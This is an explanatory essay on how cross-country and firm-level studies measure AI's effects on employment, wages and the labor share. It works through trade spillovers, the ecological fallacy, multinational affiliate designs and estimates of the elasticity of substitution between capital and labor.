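In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person in OECD countries. Cheaper goods and services from abroad account for up to half of the gain in some Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries. A country that adopted no AI while all others did would also pay less for imports, but its exporters would lose sales to more productive rivals, so its income might not rise much.

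A cross-country regression measures only the gap in outcomes between high and low adopters. Suppose AI raises real wages by 3% in an adopting country and by 1% in a trading partner that uses none. The estimated effect is 2%, a third less than the adopting country's true gain. If competition instead lowers the partner's wages by 1%, the estimate is 4%, which is too large. The relative effect therefore differs from the aggregate effect even if the analyst has controlled for every confounder.

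One way to test for this is to add a measure of partners' AI use, weighted by their shares of a country's imports. A country that buys 60% of its imports from a partner where 40% of workers use AI, and the rest from one where 10% do, would have a value of 28%. The import shares should date from before AI spread, since AI may change where a country buys. Trading partners may also learn from each other, so their adoption rates may not be independent evidence. With strong learning, the productivity gains in the model triple in some Latin American countries.

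The model by Filippucci and colleagues can't show whether AI complements or substitutes for labor, because they assume that the share of people in work stays constant. They also leave out the production of AI and its cost, so the model doesn't track users' payments to AI companies.

### When AI displaces workers in one country and earns income in another

Those payments affect the labor share. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $100 billion, of which workers receive $60 billion. Companies in the buying country replace $5 billion of work with AI subscriptions that cost $4 billion, and the displaced workers find no other jobs. A company in the selling country provides the AI, pays $1 billion to new staff and keeps $3 billion.

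| After AI, $ billion | Buying country | Selling country | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 55 | 61 | 116 |
| Profits | 41 | 43 | 84 |
| GDP | 96 | 104 | 200 |
| Labor share | 57.3% | 58.7% | 58.0% |

All the job losses are in the buying country, where total pay falls by 8.3%. Its labor share falls by only 2.7 points because it imports the subscriptions, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If the country had made the AI itself, its labor share would have fallen by 4 points, to 56%. The selling country's labor share falls by 1.3 points even though nobody there loses a job.

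Comparing the two countries by how much AI they *use* gives a 1.4-point fall in the labor share, about half the actual fall in the country that buys AI. Comparing them by how much AI they *produce* is more misleading, because wages rose in the country that produces AI and fell in the one that doesn't. This makes AI look like a complement to labor, although it only replaced workers.

The labor share of gross national product (GNP) also depends on who owns the AI company. GDP counts income earned within a country's borders, whereas GNP counts income its residents earn anywhere. If residents of the buying country own half of the AI company, they receive $1.5 billion of its profits, and the labor share of the country's GNP is 56.4%.

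Reshef and Santoni show that counting capital income by who owns the capital, rather than by where it is used, can make a large difference for ordinary foreign investment. They estimated how much capital income flowed between countries in 2007 because companies in one country owned factories and offices in another. Counting income by owner raised the capital share in the United States, Japan and much of Western Europe, and lowered it in China, Ireland and many Eastern European countries. They estimated a net inflow of $86 billion to the United States, reasonably close to the official figure of $109 billion for all net income from abroad. The working paper's abstract has the direction reversed, with labor shares in GNP higher for countries that own more abroad than foreigners own in them. The paper's calculation implies that they are lower, which also follows from the definition of GNP.

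These estimates cover only direct ownership, so they miss holdings such as a German saver's shares in an American company. Trade statistics also miss some services that multinational companies provide to their own subsidiaries, which could include AI. But when Filippucci and colleagues corrected for this unreported trade, the estimated gains from foreign AI rose only moderately, and only in a few countries.

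The best protection is to use total labor income per working-age person as the main outcome, because it does not depend on where the AI company's profits are located. The analyst can also report the labor share of both GDP and GNP, and can combine countries as a further check. In the example, the labor share of the two countries combined falls by 2 points whoever owns the AI company.

### The pandemic, interest rates and labor law

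The recovery from COVID-19 overlapped with the spread of generative AI, and the size of a country's recession depended on the same mix of jobs that determines its AI exposure. Suppose unemployment in a country that depends on tourism rose from 7% in 2019 to 11% in 2020 and returned to 7% by 2023. In a country with many office jobs that could be done from home, it rose from 5% to 6% and returned to 5%. A regression that starts in 2020 would show unemployment falling 3 points less in the office-job country, which is more exposed to AI, so AI would look like a substitute for labor. A regression that starts in 2019 would show no difference between the two countries.

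The comparison should therefore start before the pandemic. It also helps to control for how much unemployment rose in each country in 2020, and to let the effect of that rise differ from year to year. Generative AI did not cause the 2020 recession, so this control removes none of generative AI's effect.

Interest rates also changed while AI was spreading, which makes countries harder to compare. The US Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, while the Bank of Japan kept its rate just below zero until 2024. Year fixed effects can't remove this difference between countries. If higher rates slow hiring and the countries that raised them most also adopted AI faster, the bias makes AI look like a substitute. The same overlap in timing is why the cause of the fall in US job vacancies is disputed.

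Euro area countries share one policy rate, so comparing them with one another removes most of the difference in monetary policy. The rate still affects some economies more strongly than others, for instance because mortgage payments adjust to it faster in some countries.

Controlling for interest rates is reasonable for 2022 and 2023, when central banks were responding mainly to inflation. It is less reasonable later, when investment in AI may itself raise rates. In Wabenga Yango's model, an improvement in AI raises the real interest rate because firms want more capital, and longer lives lower it because people save more for retirement. An aging country that adopts AI quickly could therefore have a flat interest rate even if both effects are large. The model has no international capital flows, which would tend to even out rates across countries and make both effects harder to see in a comparison.

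Labor-market institutions could bias the estimate in either direction because δ could be positive or negative. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that union bargaining, employment protection and labor taxes were associated with more robots, presumably because these policies and practices make workers more expensive. Filippucci and colleagues cite a suggestion that strict labor rules slowed Europe's adoption of new technology by making it harder for companies to reorganize.

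Institutions also change how a country responds to AI, and fixed effects do not remove that difference. Suppose AI reduces the hours of work that firms want by 4% in two countries. In one, firms dismiss 4% of their staff. In the other, dismissal is expensive, so firms cut jobs by 1% and hours per worker by 3%. Jobs fall four times as much in the first country, but total hours fall by about 4% in both, so total hours are a better outcome to measure. The analyst can also let the effect of AI vary with employment protection, using the rules in force before 2022 because current rules may be a response to AI. For instance, if a government starts to subsidize shorter working weeks to prevent layoffs caused by AI, controlling for the subsidy would remove part of AI's effect.

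### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

Some confounders will remain unmeasured, but the omitted-variable formula shows how strong they must be to explain a result. Paul and colleagues estimated that unemployment was 0.6 percentage points lower after 2018 for each standard deviation of AI exposure. If AI had no effect, a confounder must account for the whole difference, so the product of its effect on unemployment and its association with AI exposure (γ × δ) must equal −0.6.

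Suppose a country with one standard deviation more AI exposure has 0.7 standard deviations more of a confounder. To explain the correlation between exposure and lower unemployment, the confounder would have to lower unemployment by about 0.9 percentage points per standard deviation. If the link were weaker, at 0.3, the required effect would be 2 points, which is a lot when average unemployment is 7.4%. A factor only loosely related to exposure is therefore an unlikely explanation. Income per person and the share of office workers are closely related to exposure, and it is easy to believe that they have an effect of 0.9 points.

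## What country averages say about workers and firms

Suppose an analyst has accounted for aging, trade and the pandemic and still finds that employment grew faster in countries that use more AI. That could happen even if workers who use AI lost jobs, as long as other workers gained more. Concluding from the country averages that AI users did well would be an ecological fallacy, which can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size.

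### Immigrants and illiteracy in 1930

The standard example comes from the US census. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared foreign birth with illiteracy among 97 million people aged ten and over. Of the foreign-born, 9.9% were illiterate, against 3.1% of people born in the United States. Robinson reports a correlation across individuals of 0.118, and the published counts (in thousands) confirm it:

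(1,304 × 81,441 − 2,614 × 11,913) / √(13,217 × 84,055 × 3,918 × 93,354) = 0.118

The numerator is illiterate immigrants times literate natives, minus illiterate natives times literate immigrants. The denominator is the square root of the product of the total numbers of immigrants, natives, illiterate people and literate people.

When Robinson compared the 48 states instead, the correlation between the shares of foreign-born and illiterate residents was −0.526. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were three times as likely to be illiterate.

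The sign flips because of where immigrants lived. *Open data and ecological fallacy*, a post on R-bloggers, reprints some of the state figures, which seem to count white residents only. In California, 18.5% of residents were foreign-born. About 5.7% of them were illiterate, compared with 0.3% of natives, so the state's overall rate was 1.3%. In New Mexico, 3.1% of residents were foreign-born, and the illiteracy rate was 7.7% both among natives and in the whole population. Immigrants had mostly settled in states where nearly all the natives could read, so the correlation between states reflects the natives' schooling more than the immigrants'.

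State totals are not enough to determine the illiteracy rate among immigrants. If we knew only that 18.5% of Californians were immigrants and 1.3% of Californians were illiterate, we could conclude only that the immigrants' illiteracy rate was between zero and 6.9%, the rate if every illiterate Californian were an immigrant.

Robinson's equation, rearranged, connects the two levels:

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

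Here r is the correlation across individuals, r_e the correlation across areas, and r_w the average correlation within areas. Each η measures how strongly a characteristic clusters by area, from 0 (the same rate in every area) to 1 (everyone in an area is alike). Since r is positive and r_e is negative for immigrants, r_w must be larger than 0.118. This contradicts Robinson's view that the correlation within areas is never stronger than the correlation in the whole population.

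The equation also explains why correlations tend to be stronger for larger areas. When Robinson merged the states into nine census divisions, the correlation went from −0.526 to −0.619. A weak correlation between AI and employment may likewise grow stronger when countries are merged into world regions, even though merging adds no new information.

Group data can sometimes give the right answer for individuals. *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* recounts how the statistician Leo Goodman worked out the conditions for this a few years after Robinson's paper. Roughly, the rate for each kind of person must be unrelated to how many of that kind live in an area. Illiteracy among the native-born broke this condition because it was lowest where immigrants were most numerous. For AI, job growth in occupations that don't use it would have to be unrelated to how much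 AI a country uses, which is hard to believe when rich countries use the most.

### Three countries where the sign flips

The table shows three invented countries, each with 1,000 workers.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in AI-using occupations | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Job growth in AI-using occupations | −3% | 0% | +3% |
| Job growth in other occupations | +1% | +4% | +7% |
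| Total job growth | +0.6% | +2.8% | +5.0% |

In every country, employment in AI-using occupations grows 4 points less than in the others. But total job growth is fastest in country C, which uses the most AI. Across countries, 10 more points of AI use go with 1.1 points more job growth. Extending that slope from 0% to 100% AI use would predict that AI-using occupations grow 11 points faster than the others, when they actually grow 4 points slower.

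Country C outgrows country A by 4.4 points, and the difference has two parts:

- **Within countries:** C has 40 points more of its workers in occupations that grow 4 points less, which lowers its growth by 1.6 points.
- **Between countries:** every kind of occupation grows 6 points faster in C than in A.

A regression on all 3,000 workers that ignores countries gives a slope of −2.1, which is wrong both within and between countries. It is an average of the within-country slope (−4) and the between-country slope (+11), weighted by each level's share of the variation in AI use (87.3% and 12.7%). Adding country fixed effects gives the within-country slope of −4. Including both the occupation's own AI use and the country's average AI use gives coefficients of −4 and +15. The second coefficient measures how much faster all occupations grow in a country that uses more AI.

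The +15 is hard to interpret because it could have more than one cause. If AI makes services cheaper and people richer, they buy more of everything, and all occupations grow. A construction boom in country C could produce the same figure. Country fixed effects remove the +15 in either case, so an analyst who reports only the −4 describes occupations correctly but may leave out most of AI's effect on jobs.

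Robinson's example has the same gap. Researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health later re-analyzed the 1930 census and, according to Harvard Medical School, accepted Robinson's calculations but thought others had read too much into them. Illiteracy differed between states by more than their mix of residents could explain, so a person's state mattered as well as their individual characteristics. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes the overreaction to Robinson as a belief that associations between individuals are always closer to the truth than associations between groups.

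Data on individuals in many countries let researchers separate the traits of workers from the traits of countries, which country averages alone would not do. Henseke studied 35 European countries, where the share of workers using generative AI ranged from under 3% to 25%. The study found that exposure to AI predicted use more strongly among workers with more skills and more say in how their organization runs, and in countries with more digitalization and workplace training.

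Job losses in AI-exposed industries similarly don't necessarily mean that firms using AI are cutting jobs. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), three economists at Denmark's central bank, found that exposed industries were losing employment, but adoption explained only about a quarter of the relationship between an industry's exposure and its employment. The rest arose because exposed industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

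### From a relative gap to a national total

An analyst who has data on workers or firms can make the reverse mistake and treat a gap between groups as a change in the whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, for example, put employment of young US workers in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed peers, and found no widespread job displacement across the economy. The two findings are compatible. The total change in employment is

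total change = u + s × g

where u is the change among unexposed workers, s is the exposed share of the workforce, and g is the gap between exposed and unexposed workers. In the invented economy below, 40% of workers are exposed and the gap is always −5 points.

| Unexposed workers | Exposed workers | Gap | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | −1% | −5 points | +2% |
| +2% | −3% | −5 points | no change |
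| 0% | −5% | −5 points | −2% |

A comparison of exposed and unexposed workers estimates only the gap between them, because effects common to both groups, such as those of lower prices or higher national income, cancel out. Multiplying that gap by the exposed share is a common shortcut for estimating the overall effect. Here it gives −2%, which is correct only if AI had no effect on unexposed workers.

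The gap can also mislead when workers move. Suppose 20 of the 400 exposed workers take jobs in unexposed occupations, which had 600 workers. Exposed employment falls by 5% and unexposed employment rises by 3.3%, so the gap is −8.3 points although nobody is out of work. The comparison counts each mover twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The same double counting occurs when firms take customers from each other.

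Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, ran into both problems even with unusually good data. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform, when it launched the business version of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in January 2023. Each company reviewed its GitHub contract on a regular date set before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot was easier at a review. Companies with early reviews therefore adopted it sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Among companies that adopted because of a review, quarterly hiring of technical workers fell by 29% after a year, from about 55 people to 39. Separations and total technical headcount did not change.

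That is strong evidence about those companies, but Raymond and Dillon warn that it does not carry over to the whole economy. Rejected applicants may find work at smaller employers, and adopters that expand may take business from competitors. At companies that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024, which suggests how large a change the comparison removes. Removing that fall is correct if higher interest rates caused it. But if some of it came from employers everywhere holding back while they waited to see what AI could do, the comparison also removed part of AI's total effect.

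*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms replace some labor with AI, but that total labor demand could still rise, for instance if the need for people to deploy and maintain AI grows faster than firms replace labor.

Estimating the total effect from the gap between groups requires a model of how the groups affect one another. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, first compared 722 US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Between 2010 and 2021, the employment-to-population ratio fell by about one percentage point more, and wages by 2.3% more, in zones with one standard deviation more AI exposure. The data cover older AI, such as machine vision, far more than chatbots. Huang then built a model of regions that trade with each other and set its parameters to reproduce these gaps.

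In that model, the national effect could be positive or negative. If AI saves adopting firms 27% of their costs, one more adopter per thousand firms raises the national employment ratio by 0.14 points and wages by 0.99%. With small savings, the effects are as low as −0.20 points and −0.8%, because AI then displaces workers without making goods much cheaper. The regional estimates are negative throughout. The sign of the national effect depends on how large the savings are, which the model assumes and regional comparisons do not test.

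Huang's effect sizes should not be taken literally. If the effect grew in proportion to adoption, a ten-point rise, or 100 more adopters per thousand firms, would roughly double US wages. AI use among Danish firms rose from 15% to 43% between 2023 and 2025, but Bonin and colleagues found that wages at adopters did not respond. Huang's result is more useful for what it shows about the signs of the estimates.

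### A study of 41 countries

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, cover 41 countries with 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records, from January 2021 to March 2026. It is the largest study of its kind, and the main result does not come from a correlation between countries. The design compares workplaces:

1. A company counts as an AI adopter if its job advertisements involve using generative AI.
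2. The study takes the foreign affiliates of adopting companies, such as a Brazilian subsidiary of an American firm, and finds comparable affiliates of other companies.
3. An event study follows the two groups over time, with an instrument for adoption.

A firm that is growing quickly may both adopt AI and hire more senior people, so comparing adopters with other firms can confuse the effect of AI with the effect of growth. Studying foreign affiliates can reduce this problem, because a parent company's decision to use AI is less likely to depend on business conditions at one subsidiary abroad. Changes in hiring at that subsidiary are therefore easier to attribute to AI.

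The junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of adopters relative to the comparison group, mainly because senior employment grew. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report on the study, puts senior employment 6.7% higher, junior employment 3% lower and the junior share 1.9 percentage points lower. It describes these as changes over five years, but given the study's design they are probably differences from the comparison group.

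These figures are consistent with each other. Suppose an affiliate has 300 junior and 700 senior workers. After the changes it has 291 and 747, so total employment is 3.8% higher and the junior share has fallen from 30% to 28%. The share would have fallen by 1.3 percentage points if only senior employment had changed, and by 0.6 if only junior employment had changed. Senior growth therefore accounts for about two thirds of the decline. Chandar and Klein Teeselink call the evidence for overall employment growth suggestive and the growth modest.

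A falling junior share doesn't necessarily mean that junior jobs were lost. In the example, the share falls from 30% to 28% if the affiliate hires 71 more senior workers and keeps every junior one, or if it loses 28 junior workers and hires nobody. Employment rises in the first case and falls in the second. The companies Raymond and Dillon studied look more like the second case. Their hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while their hiring of experienced ones held steady.

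Senior employment at the affiliates shifted toward AI-exposed occupations. Junior employment appears to have shifted away from them, although this is less certain. Exposure scores that treat an occupation as one group would not capture this difference, because the same occupation can gain senior workers and lose junior ones.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model splits the change in each group's employment into a productivity effect, which raises a firm's demand for all its workers, and a change in the tasks that firms need the group to do. If the productivity effect were 2%, the task change would be about +4.7% for senior workers and −5% for junior ones. With no productivity effect, it would be +6.7% and −3%. The gap between the two groups is 9.7 points in both cases, so one cannot infer the productivity effect from the gap alone. The study finds suggestive evidence that the productivity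 gains are modest.

### Why use many countries at all?

Even when a study compares workplaces, including many countries helps in two ways. It provides the foreign affiliates that the design requires, and it repeats the test under different laws, wages and business cycles. The shift away from junior workers appeared in places as different as Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK, so a cause peculiar to the US technology industry, such as the hiring slump after 2022, is a poor explanation for the shift in all of them.

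In the study, junior job losses were also somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies. This is a correlation across at most 41 countries and has the usual weaknesses, but it is safer than correlating AI use with employment. Each country's figure is already a difference between affiliates, so a recession that hit all employers in a country would largely cancel out. The correlation could still reflect anything that changes the strength of AI's effect and differs between rich and poor countries. For example, richer economies may use AI more intensively, or their junior workers may do more of the office work that AI can handle.

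### What the comparison of affiliates leaves out

The control affiliates are in the same economy as the adopters. If adopters win customers from them, the control group shrinks and the comparison overstates how many jobs AI creates. If adopters spend more on suppliers and the control group grows, the comparison understates it. The study's main estimate also doesn't capture whether junior workers whom adopters turn away find jobs elsewhere. The 3.8% rise in the example is therefore not a forecast for any country's total employment.

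The main results also concern jobs rather than pay. More senior employment suggests that AI complements senior workers, but it does not show whether AI raises their wages. If many senior workers are available at the current wage, firms can hire more of them without raising pay.

Job advertisements are an imperfect sign of AI adoption. A firm that starts using a chatbot for customer service and stops recruiting posts no advertisements, so it could be counted as a non-adopter. The method is therefore likely to miss some of the firms where AI replaces the most labor. Firms that advertise for AI skills are also, by definition, hiring. The instrument should reduce this problem if it works as intended.

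*AI Diffusion Within Multinationals* (2026) reports that adoption within multinationals was incomplete between 2016 and 2022, so affiliates also don't always follow their parents. Using the parent's decision as an instrument for the affiliate's own adoption can adjust for this. If the parent's decision raises an affiliate's adoption by 40 points and lowers the junior share by 0.8 points on average, the effect per adopting affiliate is a fall of 2 points. But the adjustment assumes that the parent's decision affects the affiliate only through the affiliate's own use of AI. A company that adopts AI may also reorganize worldwide, for example by moving junior work to one cheap location. Raymond and Dillon looked for a shift of hiring toward India, where many of their companies have engineering offices, and found none. The slowdown there was, if anything, slightly steeper than at headquarters.

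A study of multinationals could also be accurate for its own sample and miss a decline among small domestic firms. Bonin and colleagues found that Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 had employment about 11% below trend by late 2025, relative to non-adopters. Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff accounted for the whole gap, while larger ones stayed on trend, which is compatible with the modest growth at multinational affiliates. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, since firms that choose AI may have been planning to change in other ways. The decline has so far barely affected total Danish employment, because these small adopters employ too few people.

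An analyst with data like these could test for effects on non-adopters by checking whether they do worse where adopters are more common. Suppose non-adopters grow by 2% in industries and countries where adopters employ 10% of the workforce, but by only 1% where adopters employ half. That would suggest that adopters grow partly at other firms' expense, so the affiliate estimate would overstate the gain in jobs. Because the test compares whole markets, the analyst would again have to rule out aging, trade and any other differences between them as explanations.

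## Estimating the elasticity of substitution from country data

A comparison of jobs or wages measures AI's effect in the years and places the data cover. An estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, would be more useful for forecasting because it can also be used to predict how firms respond as AI gets cheaper. In Wabenga Yango's economy, for instance, more AI lowers the labor share if σ is above 1 and the wage if σ is above about 3. No published study seems to have estimated σ between AI and labor by comparing countries. Economists have estimated it this way for capital in general, and their disagreement over the result shows what an estimate for AI would need.

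### From cheaper machines to an elasticity

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013), Karabarbounis and Neiman asked whether cheaper machines explain why workers receive a smaller share of business income. Between 1975 and 2012, the labor share of corporate income worldwide fell from about 64% to 59%, and it trended downward in 42 of the 59 countries with enough data. Over the same period, investment goods such as machinery and computers became about 25% cheaper relative to consumer goods.

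If capital becomes 1% cheaper to use, firms' spending on it rises by about σ − 1 percent relative to wages. Karabarbounis and Neiman turned this into a regression across countries:

[s/(1 − s)] × ŝ = γ + (σ − 1)p̂ + u

Here s is a country's average labor share, ŝ is the percentage change in that share, and p̂ is the percentage change in the relative price of investment goods. The constant γ captures factors that changed labor shares in all countries, and u is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of σ is one plus the slope on p̂.

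In their simulation of a single country, the labor share starts at 60% and falls by 2.6 percentage points when investment goods become 25% cheaper.

1. A fall of 2.6 points from 60% is a 4.3% fall, so ŝ is −4.3%.
2. Multiplying by 0.6/0.4 gives −6.5%.
3. Dividing by the price change of −25% gives 0.26, so σ is 1.26.

This calculation leaves out γ, so it attributes the whole fall in the labor share to cheaper capital, whereas a regression on several countries does not. In the invented example below, both labor shares start at 60%.

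| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the price of investment goods | 30% | 10% |
| Fall in the labor share | 5 points | 3 points |
| Left side of the equation | −12.5% | −7.5% |
| σ from this country alone | 1.42 | 1.75 |

The left side differs by 5 points between the countries and the price change by 20, so the slope is 0.25 and σ is 1.25. The constant γ is −5%, which corresponds to a 2-point fall in each country's labor share that cheaper capital doesn't explain. The two methods differ in the same way in the real data. Karabarbounis and Neiman's median estimate from single countries was 1.41, while their regression on 58 countries gave 1.25 with a standard error of 0.08. Using 1.25, they concluded that cheaper investment goods explain about half of the global fall in the labor share.

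### The price of a machine and the cost of using it

In *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, Glover and Short (2019) objected that a firm compares wages with the yearly cost of using a machine, which depends on more than the machine's price. If a machine costs $100, the real interest rate is 10% and the machine loses 10% of its value each year, using it costs $20 a year. If the interest rate falls to 8%, that cost falls to $18, so the machine becomes 10% cheaper to use even though its price has not changed.

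In this model, interest rates fall gradually while a country adjusts to cheaper machines, because consumption growth slows. The cost of using capital therefore keeps falling after machine prices have leveled off. An analyst who looks only at machine prices attributes a large change in the labor share to a small change in price, and so overstates how far σ is from 1.

Glover and Short used consumption growth as a proxy for the missing interest rate. Their baseline estimates of σ, from 77 to 86 countries, average 0.973 and are statistically indistinguishable from 1. The two studies' estimates imply opposite changes in the labor share. If the cost of using capital falls by 25%, a labor share of 60% falls by about 2.5 points when σ is 1.25 and rises by about 0.3 points when σ is 0.973.

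In the published version, Glover and Short (2020) say that leaving out consumption growth largely explains the earlier high estimates. Their numbers support this only in part. The omission multiplies the distance between σ and 1, by about 1.8 in one of their samples. That could turn a true value of 1.1 into an estimate of 1.18, but it could not turn 0.97 into 1.25. When they added consumption growth but kept Karabarbounis and Neiman's countries and method, the average estimate fell from 1.26 to 1.11. The rest of the drop must come from their other two changes, which were including countries with 10 years of data instead of 15 and using an instrument instead of a method that gives unusual countries less weight.

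### The case for an elasticity above 1

Karabarbounis and Neiman tested several other explanations for their result. One is that firms gained market power and raised their profits most in the countries where machine prices fell most, which would lower labor's share of income without any substitution of capital for labor. But if higher profits fully explained the result, the labor and capital shares would fall by the same percentage, because the profits would come out of both. Across countries, a 1% larger fall in the labor share went with only a 0.2% larger fall in the capital share (standard error 0.23).

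They also considered whether capital had become more productive in countries where it had become cheaper. Using estimates of overall productivity growth as a stand-in for capital's productivity growth, they calculated that correcting for this would lower their estimate of σ from 1.25 to 1.20. As in Glover and Short's correction, the bias only moves the estimate farther from 1, so it could not have raised the estimate above 1 if the true value were below 1.

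Karabarbounis and Neiman's best argument is that firms replace buildings and machines slowly, so a study of year-to-year changes could miss most of the substitution that eventually occurs. Many studies that find a low σ use year-to-year data, while theirs uses trends over 15 to 37 years. They also cite simulations in which the usual time-series methods produced estimates that were much too low when the true σ was above 1.

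The weakest point is the choice of labor share. When they used the labor share of the whole economy instead of the corporate sector, the relationship with prices was no longer statistically significant. They have good reason to prefer corporate data, because statisticians have to guess how much of a farmer's or shopkeeper's income is pay for work. But Glover and Short also ran their regression on corporate labor shares alone and got an average elasticity of 1.009, so better data on labor income don't settle the matter.

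### What 121 studies say together

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average was 0.9 with each study weighted equally. It fell to 0.5 after they corrected for publication bias, and to 0.3 when they also gave more weight to methods they considered better. The confidence interval for the 0.3 estimate extends up to 0.6.

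Publication bias arises when researchers or journals prefer significant results. Suppose σ is truly 0.5. A precise study with a standard error of 0.1 will almost always get a significant estimate near 0.5. A noisy study with a standard error of 0.4 gets a significant result only if its estimate is above about 0.78. If the other noisy studies go unpublished, the average published estimate is too high, and published estimates are larger where standard errors are larger. Without selection, estimates and standard errors should be unrelated, so Gechert and colleagues used the relationship between them to estimate the bias.

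Gechert and colleagues go from 0.5 to 0.3 because they trust comparisons between industries more than comparisons between countries, and studies that use data on the cost of capital more than those that use only wages. One likely reason they trust wage-only studies less is that technology can make each worker 10% more productive and so raise both output per worker and the wage by 10%. A regression of one on the other then gives a slope close to 1 whatever σ is.

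Someone who thinks long-run differences between countries are better evidence could reasonably reject the move to 0.3, but the correction for publication bias does not depend on that choice. So σ is probably below 1 for ordinary capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman may still be right that it is higher over several decades, but showing this would require a result that holds when the sample changes.

### Why one country's history cannot reveal σ

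Many of the studies in that collection follow a single economy over time. In 1978 Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that such data, however many years they cover, cannot separate σ from the direction of technical change (whether technology raises the productivity of capital or labor faster) without assumptions about how technology changes.

The relationship they had in mind is roughly

change in capital per hour = σ × change in the wage relative to the cost of capital + (σ − 1) × growth in capital's productivity relative to labor's

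Suppose that over ten years the wage rises by 20% relative to the cost of capital, and firms end up with 10% more capital per hour of work. Nobody observes the productivity term directly, and each row of the table fits these data exactly.

| σ | Contribution of prices | Contribution of technology | Growth in capital's productivity relative to labor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +16% | −6% | +30% |
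| 1.5 | +30% | −20% | −40% |

An analyst who assumes that technology was neutral will estimate an elasticity of 0.5, while one who assumes that it strongly favored labor will estimate 1.5. Comparing countries replaces this assumption with another. Karabarbounis and Neiman, like Glover and Short, assume that countries where capital became cheaper did not also see unusually fast or slow growth in capital's productivity. This assumption is easier to defend for machinery in general than for AI, because a new AI model can be both cheaper and more capable.

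### From plants to a country

Economists can also estimate σ from detailed data on individual plants. Glover and Short call this the most precise approach, though many countries lack the data. However, a plant-level estimate can't be applied directly to a country, because customers also switch between plants.

Suppose one plant spends $40 on capital and $60 on labor, and another spends $20 on capital and $80 on labor. If wages rise by 10%, the first plant's costs rise by 6% and the second's by 8%. If buyers are sensitive to price (a demand elasticity of 4), the first plant's sales grow by about 8% relative to the second's. Even if neither plant changes its mix of capital and labor, the two together use about 1.9% more capital per hour of labor. The combined σ is therefore 0.19, although each plant's σ is zero. If σ within each plant were 0.5, the combined σ would be about 0.67.

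Oberfield and Raval estimated elasticities for individual plants and then aggregated them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* gives their result for the United States as 0.5 to 0.7. Oberfield and Raval found a higher value for India, whereas the IMF found a higher value in rich economies than in emerging ones, so it is unclear whether σ rises or falls as countries develop. Either way, the common assumption that σ is the same in all countries has little support.

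### An estimate for AI in the United States

*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) estimates σ for AI directly, but only for the United States. Its production function combines college-educated workers with ordinary equipment, and then combines that bundle with AI. The estimated σ between AI and the bundle is about 0.89, so the two are gross complements. The estimate stayed below 1 every time it was repeated on resampled data.

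Their estimate may describe computers better than it describes AI. Data on AI chips begin too recently, so they used the stock of computers and peripherals, which includes ordinary office machines. They did construct a quality-adjusted price index for AI chips, which fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024. Their model also assumes that AI enters production only in a bundle with college-educated workers, which rules out direct replacement of everyone else.

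Their experiments show why an estimate of σ below 1 would be only partly reassuring even if it were exactly right. Halving the price of AI raises output by 1.0% and raises the wage of college-educated workers from 1.82 to 1.85 times that of other workers. Doubling the weight of AI in production, a rough way to represent AI doing more of the work, lowers output by 1.9% and reduces that ratio to 1.73. The elasticity is 0.89 in both experiments, so, as in Korinek and Suh's model, knowing σ is not enough to predict what happens when AI takes on more of the work.

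σ may not stay constant either. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the fixed cost of training AI for a task, which large firms can spread over more output. Applied to computer vision, the model projects that automation will reach 23% of US firms, with 60% of employment, by 2035. Along the way, σ between labor and AI declines from above 1 to below 1, and the labor share first falls and then recovers. An analyst who estimated σ early in that process and assumed it was permanent would predict a continuing fall in the labor share.

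### A study of 67 countries

Katz and Jung, in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI*, fitted a production function to quarterly data from 67 countries. It is the closest study so far to a cross-country estimate for AI, but the σ in it is between labor and physical capital. AI appears only as a multiplier on workers' productivity:

effective labor = e^(δ × AI) × number of workers

In the equation, AI is the number of visits to six chatbot sites, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and δ measures how strongly those visits raise productivity. The equation includes neither a price of AI nor a quantity of AI that a firm could buy in place of a worker, so a large positive δ would not show that AI complements labor in the sense measured by σ.

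For labor and physical capital, the estimate of σ was 0.63 in the years before ChatGPT and 0.58 from late 2022 to mid-2025. Katz and Jung interpret the change as a sign that AI has made labor and capital more complementary. The underlying parameter, ρ, went from −0.577 to −0.712, but the first figure has a standard error of 0.253, so the change is about half a standard error. They repeated the comparison with three other ways of dividing the workforce, and only the division into part-time and full-time workers showed a change of more than two standard errors.

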